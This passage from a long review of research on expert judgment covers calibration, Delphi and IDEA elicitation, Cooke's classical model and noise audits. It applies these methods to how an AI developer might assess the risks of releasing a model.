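Kahneman and Klein agree that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right. Skilled and unskilled intuitions both come to mind unprompted, and people can't tell by introspection which kind they are having. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent. A manager who hears from three colleagues that a job candidate is brilliant will feel surer than after hearing it from one, but has learned nothing more if all three heard it from the same former boss.

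They also warn that a professional may be skilled at some tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Success at the first task can lead the analyst and the analyst's clients to wrongly trust predictions about the second.

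Klein is more optimistic than Kahneman that experts will recognize the limits of their skill. Klein observes that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer directly for their mistakes, typically refuse to make judgments outside their competence. Kahneman has mostly studied people such as psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but very little on their long-term ones.

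Kahneman and Klein still disagreed on some points after their joint paper. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman was warier than Klein of intuition about unique or nearly unique problems. He also thought people need checklists most when the cues are poor, to guard against overconfidence. But even Klein said that executives should treat a gut feeling as one piece of information and then deliberately test it. His position is more modest than the one critics of intuition usually attack, and it gives little support to a delegate who overrules the evidence on a hunch.

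### Evidence from different professions

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. The review found skill among livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, among others. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

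Experts from several professions on the second list also did worse than formulas in studies comparing the two. Shanteau thought researchers had reached such different conclusions about experts because those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behavior, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at experts in fields such as physics, where the thing being judged stays the same. A delegate deciding whether to release an AI model has to predict how the model will behave and what people will do with it, which seems closer to a clinical psychologist's work than a grain inspector's.

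#### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are probably the best example of sound expert judgment. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. People who say they are 90% sure of something are typically right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters have reliable cues such as air pressure and wind patterns, learn within a day whether it rained, and repeat the exercise daily for years.

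But weather forecasters' skill has narrow limits. They are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, and forecasts more than a week ahead are no better than flipping a coin, according to Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock's essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that accuracy depended much more on what people were forecasting than on who was doing it. The human forecasters beat one computer model then in use, but were only about as accurate as a simple statistical formula, even though weather forecasting suits experts unusually well.

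#### Political forecasters

Tetlock, a psychologist and political scientist, ran the largest test of experts in a field poorly suited to expert judgment. As the youngest member of a committee on the Soviet Union during the Cold War, Tetlock had noticed that eminent experts contradicted one another and did not change their minds when they heard counterarguments. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Tetlock then collected forecasts over about 20 years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialties. They made about 28,000 predictions, made up of 82,361 probability estimates. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or gain.

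In the study behind Tetlock's 2005 book, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. According to a review of the book's sequel, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not happen.

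The average combines two groups of experts who performed differently. One group applied a favorite theory to everything, often called events certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. Experts in the other group drew on many ideas, were less sure of themselves, and did better, sometimes beating the simple rule. The groups did not differ in qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock later said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that citing the study as grounds for ignoring experts altogether is a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

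Kahneman and Klein seem to go too far when they conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because the environment has almost no valid cues. Gardner and Tetlock report that formal statistical models beat everyone in the study, so there must have been some regularities that the experts failed to use.

Kahneman and Klein admit that it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether an environment is valid enough to meet the first condition, and they infer that political forecasting is hopeless partly from experts' poor results. If experts' success is the only evidence that valid cues exist, explaining that success by the cues is circular. A formula that predicts well would be independent evidence of the cues, but an organization that has such a formula has less need of the expert.

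### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice doesn't help if the feedback is misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people clear and prompt feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. He gave the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a hospital patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Each new case then seemed to confirm the physician's intuition.

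Most wicked environments are less dramatic. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hired turn out but seldom learn about the people they rejected. Suppose a manager hires 10 of 100 applicants and 8 do well. If 80 of the 100 would have done well, hiring at random would have worked equally well on average. But the manager never sees the other 90 at work, and will probably feel like a good judge of character. Emergency doctors have a related problem, since they see the immediate result of a treatment but often not the long-term one.

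Years of experience in such a job may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Training doesn't always help either. Shop managers who sell out of an item don't know how many more they should have ordered, while those with stock left over can count the excess. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position underestimate demand even when they have been taught the principles involved and have an incentive to be accurate.

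Experts can partly make up for a poor learning environment by studying other people's cases. Medical students start with the results of thousands of past studies, and pilots use simulators to practice for emergencies they may never face in the air. Anyone who judges AI releases will have handled only a few cases in person, but the chance to learn from others is a good reason not to dismiss their expertise. This kind of learning still depends on someone having observed the outcomes correctly. Doctors misjudged the effects of bloodletting and taught it to their students for centuries.

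### Four questions to ask about an expert

A good record of past predictions is the most direct evidence that an expert deserves discretion. Few experts have such a record, so it also helps to know whether their work could have taught them the skill they claim.

1. Are there valid cues? Somebody should be able to find signs that distinguish the bad cases from the good ones, even if the expert can't name them at first.
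2. How many cases has the expert judged? Only cases of the same task count, including realistic simulations. Thirty years of auditing accounts may include very little practice at detecting fraud.
3. How quickly and clearly does the expert learn what happened? The answer should cover the cases they turned down as well as the ones they approved, and should consider whether their own actions helped to bring about the result.
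4. Is there a recorded track record? The expert should have written down each prediction, preferably as a probability, before the outcome was known. Someone else should then have counted the misses and false alarms and compared them with those of a simple rule.

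## The case for structured judgment

An AI developer has too few recorded outcomes to build an actuarial rule, and its specialists have had little chance to show that their unaided judgment is reliable. People who favor structured judgment accept both points. They would still ask the experts, but would decide beforehand which questions the experts answer, when they may see one another's answers, and how to turn the answers into a verdict. They hope this will prevent errors such as deferring to the most senior person, without losing knowledge that nobody has managed to write into a rule.

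The methods below differ in whether a calculation or a person produces the final judgment. Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model usually end with a calculation, as in Sawyer's trait ratings. The mediating assessments protocol and the HCR-20 leave the verdict to a person but control the steps that person takes first.

### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the Delphi method in 1963. Suppose a developer wants to know how likely criminals are to use a new model in a major cyberattack within a year. Under the Delphi method, a coordinator asks a dozen specialists, who each reply privately with a probability and their reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone all the probabilities and reasons with the names removed, and the specialists may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the coordinator reports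 the average, preferably with the remaining disagreement.

*The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use in conservation, lists reduced social pressure among the method's major strengths. Because answers are anonymous, a junior engineer can contradict the head of research without either knowing it. But anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. A specialist with good grounds for saying 30% may come down to 10% out of caution after seeing that everyone else said 5%. The final figures don't show whether people learned from one another or simply gave in.

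### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another between two private rounds of estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialty. It doesn't recommend looking for the most eminent experts, because age, publications and peers' recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well.

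Each expert first investigates the question alone. For a quantity, they answer in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The best guess comes third because people who name it first tend to stay too close to it. Experts are also less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence than when everyone must give a 90% range. The analyst then widens or narrows all the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 30 and a range of 20 to 60 with 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60 to get an 80% range of about 17 to 70. An expert who dislikes the result can change it in the next round.

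A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and expose different readings of the question, not to reach agreement. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values.

In one of the guide's examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or less, but the other's estimate was so high that the first-round average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. One bad answer can badly distort a small group's average, and here discussion was enough to correct most of the error.

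### Mediating assessments

Daniel Kahneman's assessments of Israeli officer candidates were almost worthless, but he later designed a better interview for army recruits, which he described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers scored six traits one at a time, using factual questions about the recruit's past. They hated the method, so he let them add an overall score at the end, after closing their eyes and imagining the recruit as a soldier. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the intuitive overall score did as well as the sum.

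In 2019, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this idea into a procedure for company boards in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They compare a strategic option, such as buying another company, to a job candidate. Before looking at the evidence, the decision makers list a handful of separate questions that matter to the choice. Different people or teams then assess each question without seeing the other assessments, preferably by comparing the case with similar past ones. At the final meeting, members take one question at a time, score it privately, discuss their differences and score it again. They discuss the decision as a whole only after scoring every question, and may then use their intuition. Kahneman told The Washington Post that an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

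A delegate could use the protocol to judge separately how much a model would help a novice attacker, how well its safeguards resist determined users, how much the tests might have missed, and how quickly the company could withdraw the model. Otherwise, an impressive safeguards report may make the capability results look less worrying than they are. The protocol does not prescribe averaging the scores, which suits this purpose because a model that would be very useful to terrorists and has weak safeguards is dangerous however well it does on everything else.

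The evidence for the protocol is indirect and comes mainly from research on hiring, where interviewers see many candidates and eventually learn how some of them turned out. Boards make few acquisitions and can't learn how the ones they rejected would have gone. It seems very plausible that separate assessments help in such cases too, but the army interviews don't prove it.

### The HCR-20 and violence risk

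Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess violent patients have used structured judgment for decades, and they later learn whether those patients were violent again. Christopher Webster and colleagues in Canada developed the HCR-20 in the 1990s as an alternative to actuarial tools like the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. The HCR-20 lists 20 risk factors drawn from research and clinical experience. Ten are historical, such as past violence and substance use. Five concern the patient's current clinical state, such as active symptoms or lack of insight, and five concern the future, such as whether the patient will have support and somewhere stable to live.

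The assessor gathers records and interviews the patient, then decides whether each factor is present, partly present or absent. In the current version, they also judge how relevant each factor is to this patient, work out why the patient has been violent before, and describe the kinds of violence that might happen next and what could prevent them. Finally, they rate the risk as low, moderate or high. No formula connects the 20 factors to the rating, so a patient with few risk factors can still be rated high-risk if one of them is a stated plan to kill somebody.

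Many researchers have nevertheless turned the factors into numbers and added them up, which makes the HCR-20 a mechanical rule. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) compared this total with the assessors' own final ratings for 100 forensic patients released into the community in Canada. The ratings predicted later violence, and they improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the total. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool, so it would help to see the result replicated by people with less of a stake in it.

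Comparisons with other tools are less encouraging. Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) pooled studies of nine tools, including the HCR-20 and several actuarial ones, and found that all of them predicted violence with about the same moderate accuracy. Much of the HCR-20 evidence in such reviews is based on the total score, so the similar results are better evidence about the choice of factors than about the assessor's final judgment. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) reviewed predictions of whether sex offenders would reoffend and found that structured professional judgment was more accurate than unstructured judgment but less accurate than actuarial tools.

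On this evidence, an organization that has a tested actuarial rule gains little accuracy by replacing it with structured judgment. But organizations that have only unstructured judgment, as AI developers do, would probably gain something from adding structure.

### Testing the experts with Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a method that, unlike those described so far, tests how good the experts are. His "classical model" mixes the questions the organization cares about with test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. It then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions.

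Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say that a good test question should come from the experts' own field and closely resemble the real questions. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work because experts are no better at them than anyone else, and their answers don't predict how they will do in their field. Analysts often use unpublished data or official figures soon to be published. The experts needn't know the answers, but they should be able to judge how uncertain they are.

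#### The calibration score

For every question, the expert gives three numbers: the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert predicting how many of 1,000 harmful requests a model will comply with might say 10, 40 and 150. The expert then sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 10, an even chance that it is below 40, and a 95% chance that it is below 150. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

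The analyst counts where the true answers actually landed. Call the expected shares *p* and the observed shares *s*. The distance between them is:

*I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)*

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval counts as zero. If the shares match exactly, *I* is zero. The analyst multiplies *I* by twice the number of questions, *N*, and compares the result with a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the shares must add up to 1, so any three of them determine the fourth.) The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

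Suppose an expert answers ten test questions. The true value falls below the expert's range three times, above it three times, and in each of the two middle intervals twice. The two outer intervals together add 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 1.08, to *I*, and the two middle ones add 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about −0.32. *I* is therefore about 0.75, and 2*N·I* is about 15. The table compares this expert with three others.

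| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | 2*N·I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges far too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Ranges about right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Ranges perhaps too wide | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Estimates mostly too high | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7.6 | 0.06 |

The overconfident expert's score is about 400 times lower than that of the expert in the second row. The chi-square curve is only approximate with ten questions, so small differences mean little, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the approximation. The last expert scores poorly despite giving ranges of reasonable width, because the true answer was below their median nine times out of ten.

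#### Information, weights and the cut-off

The third expert shows why calibration isn't enough. An expert who gives enormous ranges will rarely miss the true value, but the ranges will be of little help. The model therefore also gives each expert an information score, which measures how concentrated their answers are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15 on that question, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23.

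The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score. Information scores typically differ between experts in the same study by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their combined scores. The software chooses the cut-off at which the weighted panel would have scored best on the test questions.

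Experts can be very badly calibrated, as a study of the Great Lakes shows. Nine specialists estimated how much damage invasive species had done since ocean-going ships began to reach the lakes. They also answered 13 test questions about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006. Colson and Cooke report calibration scores ranging from 0.45 down to around a billionth, and the expert with the worst calibration gave the most precise answers. Only two of the nine received any weight, about 65% and 35%, based on combined scores for calibration and precision of 0.124 and 0.068. The weighted panel had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a panel that averaged all nine experts equally. But the two panels' central estimates of the damage were similar, and the main difference was that the equal panel's ranges were about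 a third wider.

#### The record, and the dispute about it

Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 that used the model, with about 320 experts in total. Only 87 experts (27%) had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. The experts were well established in their fields, but most could not state their own uncertainty accurately.

The weighted panel had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 31 of the 33 studies. (*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, an earlier paper by Colson and Cooke on the same studies, gives 32 in its abstract.) However, the analysts chose the weights using the same test questions they then used to compare the panels, which favors the weighted panel.

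Critics therefore asked how well the weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. Some researchers leave out one test question at a time, recalculate the weights from the rest, and test the panel on the missing question. Cooke objects that this is biased against the model, because an expert who did badly on question 7 gets more weight when it is left out, and the panel is then tested on that same question. Other researchers leave out several questions at a time, but there are only about ten in total. If too few are used to set the weights, researchers can't tell good experts from bad ones, and if too few are left for testing, they can't tell good panels from bad ones. Colson and Cooke used a summary measure meant to balance these problems, and the weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian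 Carp Establishment* likewise found that a weighted panel did somewhat worse on questions outside the sample but still beat an equally weighted one.

Weighting won in 26 of 33 studies, which is a good record, though one of the two people reporting it invented the method. The wins were also on test questions. None of the 33 studies has outcomes for the questions the organizations wanted answered, and only 2 of 45 earlier studies do. The case for weighting assumes that people who know their limits on the test questions also know them on the real ones. This is reasonable if the questions are alike, but nobody has been able to check it properly.

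In these studies, an expert picked at random had about a one in four chance of scoring above 0.05. The equally weighted panels almost always scored above it, and the worst of them scored 0.04. So a developer that relied on a panel instead of one respected specialist would avoid most of the bad calibration without any test questions, though its ranges would be wider. Asking the experts to choose the best among themselves does not work nearly as well, because they reward years of experience and publications, which have little to do with scores on the test.

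How the analyst averages also matters. Suppose one expert puts a risk between 0% and 10% and another puts it between 90% and 100%. Averaging their lower and upper limits, as the IDEA guide recommends for simplicity, gives 45% to 55%, a narrow range that lies outside both experts' estimates. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the limits produced calibration scores below 0.05. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this kind of evidence and call for more research on which method to use.

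### Panels on AI risk

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI, and their experts have disagreed in just this way.

#### Two groups that reached different answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop based on IDEA. Researchers from SaferAI, a nonprofit, and the French institute Inria ran it to turn scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, into probabilities of real harm. They asked experts to imagine a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems. Without AI, the group has a 25% chance of creating and installing malware. The experts were asked how much that chance would rise if the group had a model that could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder.

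Seven specialists from companies, universities and government bodies completed the exercise, but the researchers excluded two for misreading the question. The specialists worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organization placed in different groups. For the easiest puzzle, nearly everyone's final estimate was between 25% and 30%. For the hardest, the three remaining specialists in one group estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both estimated 38%. The average was 58%, at least 12 percentage points from every individual estimate.

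The groups had settled on different arguments. One thought that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a model able to solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that real attacks are messy and that solving isolated puzzles says little about them. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance in who was in which group. Still, if the company had convened only one group, it would have heard a firm consensus without learning that similar specialists would reject it. Developers could guard against this cheaply by running two panels that don't talk to each other.

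#### A whole attack, step by step

A larger SaferAI project extended the method to complete attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided each type of attack into four parts: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change these figures for one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. The nine gave ranges and reasons, discussed them in a workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again. To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, with equal odds, and drew values for the whole attack from that expert's ranges, which preserves the experts' disagreement in the final result.

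The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities have no such limit. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty, by giving wider ranges, when their estimates were far from the group's average. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. This check doesn't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong together.

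Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates for this one scenario, and the process took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. On the scenario that both had assessed, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplied through the whole attack, these differences could change the estimated increase in risk by more than a factor of ten. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did, which could easily be mistaken for greater certainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), by another group, argues for simulated panels, which would certainly be quicker. But even perfect agreement with human experts would be weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody has tested how accurate the humans are. Murray and colleagues advise against using their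 exact numbers for decisions.

#### A panel of 272

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, used Delphi to survey 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk in which they claimed expertise, the specialists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the specialists saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. The researchers then averaged the answers without weighting anyone by past accuracy.

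On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. They rated dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5%, or about 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. The researchers' interval of 17% to 26% around the first figure shows how uncertain the average is, not the range of expert opinion. The specialists disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and three rounds of feedback did not resolve the disagreement.

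Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and they rated only the risks they specialize in. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, although some of the gap between the two groups comes from the tournaments' much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The study included no test questions, so we can't use it to judge whether the worried specialists or the relaxed ones know more. It also covered AI in general, so a delegate could not use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

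### Test questions for a release decision

A developer would need perhaps ten questions whose answers would soon be known to use Cooke's model. These would be much easier to find than the several hundred past cases that Grove and Meehl wanted for testing a formula, because a single release produces many measurable results. The experts would have to answer before seeing the data, and anyone running the tests would have to skip the questions about them.

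Experts could predict some results that would be known before the decision, such as the model's score on a dangerous-capability test that staff have yet to run, or how many hours outside testers will need to get past the safeguards. Other results would come too late for the current model but could be used to weight the experts' judgments about the next one. For example, experts could predict how many accounts the company will ban for attempted cybercrime in the first 90 days, or how many serious flaws outsiders will report.

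These questions are easier than the real one. An expert may predict test scores very well and still have no idea how often criminals would use the same abilities to cause damage. The two SaferAI groups had the same information about the puzzles but disagreed about what it meant outside them, and questions about test scores would not have shown which group was right.

Better questions would ask experts to predict from test results what happens in practice, in cases where somebody can check the answer. A developer could give novices a realistic but harmless laboratory or hacking task, let half of them use the model, and ask the experts beforehand how much more often that half will succeed. Murray and colleagues recommended such trials after their pilot as a more direct measure of risk, and the trials would test the experts equally well. They are slow and expensive, and a company might manage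 only two or three per release, so it would have to pool questions across several releases or with other developers.

Even a good set of test questions would leave out the rarest outcomes. An expert who gives well-judged ranges for how well novices will do in a trial has shown that they know the limits of their knowledge on that task. But if that expert puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000 and a colleague puts it at 1 in 100,000, their answers to ten such questions give only a weak reason to prefer either figure.

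## How much assessors disagree with one another

A developer can find out how widely its assessors differ when they read the same evidence, and therefore how far a verdict depends on who gave it, even though it may never learn which estimate of a rare disaster was closer to the truth. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call such differences noise, which they define as "variability in judgments that should be identical". They think most organizations have far more of it than their leaders suspect.

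### Bias and noise

Suppose five assessors read the same file on a new model and each estimates the chance that criminals will use it in a major cyberattack within a year. Suppose also that the true chance is 20%, though nobody could know this in practice.

| Assessor | Estimate (%) | Error | Error squared | Distance from the average estimate | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −16 | 256 | −8 | 64 |
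| B | 8 | −12 | 144 | −4 | 16 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 100 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 12 | −8 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 26 | +6 | 36 | +14 | 196 |
| Average | 12 | −8 | 120 | 0 | 56 |

The assessors' average estimate is 12%, which is 8 points too low. This gap is their bias. The scatter of their estimates around that average is noise. The average of the squared errors, a standard measure of inaccuracy that counts large errors heavily, is 120, the sum of the bias squared (64) and the noise squared (56).

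The two always add up in this way. Each assessor's error *e* is the average error *b* plus the assessor's own distance *d* from the average estimate, so *e² = b² + 2bd + d²*. When we average this over all the assessors, the middle term disappears because the distances above and below the average cancel out. That leaves:

*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

So an organization that halves its noise improves its accuracy by the same amount whether its bias is large or small.

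The simplest way to reduce noise is to average several people's estimates. Suppose the company has a large pool of assessors like these five and averages the estimates of *n* of them, picked at random. If their errors are independent, the sum of *n* estimates has *n* times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n²*, so the average has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. The bias stays at 8 points because the pool's estimates are, on average, 8 points too low. The expected squared error is therefore 64 + 56/*n*, which is 120 for one assessor, about 75 for five and about 69 for twelve, and never falls below 64 however many people the company asks.

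Assessors' errors are rarely independent. People who work in the same building and read the same test report tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two assessors have correlation *ρ*, averaging *n* assessments leaves a share *ρ + (1 − ρ)/n* of the noise variance. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies this formula to judges who share leanings. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging twelve assessments removes less than half of the variance, compared with eleven-twelfths if the errors were independent.

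In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony points out that if the boss gives an estimate first in a meeting, everyone else's will drift toward it. The group then appears to agree, but it has lost most of the benefit of asking several people.

### Severity, particular cases and passing moods

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise comes from differences in how severe people are overall. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their ideas to cancer treatment, gives the example of an oncologist who consistently marks out a larger area for radiation than a colleague. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people react to particular cases, as when two oncologists are equally cautious overall but treat different types of tumor more aggressively. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total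 noise.

The invented estimates below show how to separate them.

| Assessor | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Model 3 (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 14 | 26 | 16 |
| G | 6 | 22 | 32 | 20 |
| H | 16 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

On average, F is 4 points below the group and H is 4 points above it. The variance of the three assessors' general leanings (−4, 0 and +4) is the level noise squared, about 10.7. G matches the group on average but is 4 points below it on Model 1 and 2 points above it on each of the others, which a difference in severity alone can't explain. Subtracting each assessor's general leaning from their differences with the group's average on each model leaves nine differences. The average of their squares is the pattern noise squared, about 4.4. The two squared terms add up to about 15.1, which is also the variance of the estimates for each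 model, averaged across the models.

Level noise is fairly easy to correct once somebody has measured it, because the company can add 4 points to F's estimates and subtract 4 from H's. Pattern noise is harder to correct because nobody knows in advance how G will react to Model 4.

Some apparent pattern noise is occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgments from day to day. Fingerprint examiners sometimes change their minds when they see the same prints again weeks later, according to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book. The only way to detect occasion noise is to give people the same case twice without their noticing.

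### What noise audits have found

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe, in an earlier article also called *Noise*, a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices gave very different quotes, and the customer took the business elsewhere. In a noise audit, an organization creates this situation deliberately. It writes up realistic cases, gives the same ones to many of its staff, and has each person judge them independently. It also asks managers beforehand how much disagreement they expect. Collins observes that an audit doesn't require knowing the right answers, because two inconsistent decisions can't both be right. An organization can therefore run one even when outcomes take years to appear.

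Researchers usually measure disagreement by dividing the difference between two people's answers by the average of those answers, then taking the mean or median over all pairs of people. At an insurance company that Kahneman and a colleague audited, the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%. If one underwriter charged $10,000, another would typically have charged about $17,600. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%, or $10,000 against about $11,050. One senior executive at the insurer estimated that disagreement among underwriters cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because high quotes drove customers away and low ones lost money.

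#### Judges

The most thorough audits have been of judges. In 1974, 50 federal judges in New York and neighboring states received 30 presentence reports, the files on an offender that a judge reads before passing sentence. They got five a week for six weeks, and the total was about half the number of sentences a judge normally passed in a year. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, report that the sentences in one case ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. At least six judges gave that offender 15 years or more, and at least six gave 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases that represented the courts' ordinary work, the judges were not unanimous on whether to send the offender to prison.

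Almost all the judges were severe in some cases and mild in others, so most of the noise was pattern noise, possibly with some occasion noise that the study could not separate. Experience on the bench didn't seem to reduce the disagreement. Judges in one district regularly met to discuss one another's cases before sentencing, but they still differed widely when they sentenced alone. So a developer should not assume that years of release meetings have taught its staff to judge alike.

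In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) gave federal judges across the country 16 invented cases, each with seven facts about the crime and the offender. These facts explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and how severe each judge was overall explained 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to the same fact. They disagreed, for instance, about how serious fraud was compared with bank robbery. Overall severity mattered more here than in the New York study, perhaps because the judges had only seven facts to react to. Clancy and colleagues accept that judges might have disagreed less if they had been given more information.

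Real caseloads confirm some of this disagreement. Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* compared judges with similar mixes of cases and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. Averages capture only level noise, the differences in judges' overall severity, so this gap looks much less alarming than the audit results. A judge who is too hard on robbers and too soft on fraudsters may still have an ordinary average.

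#### Radiologists

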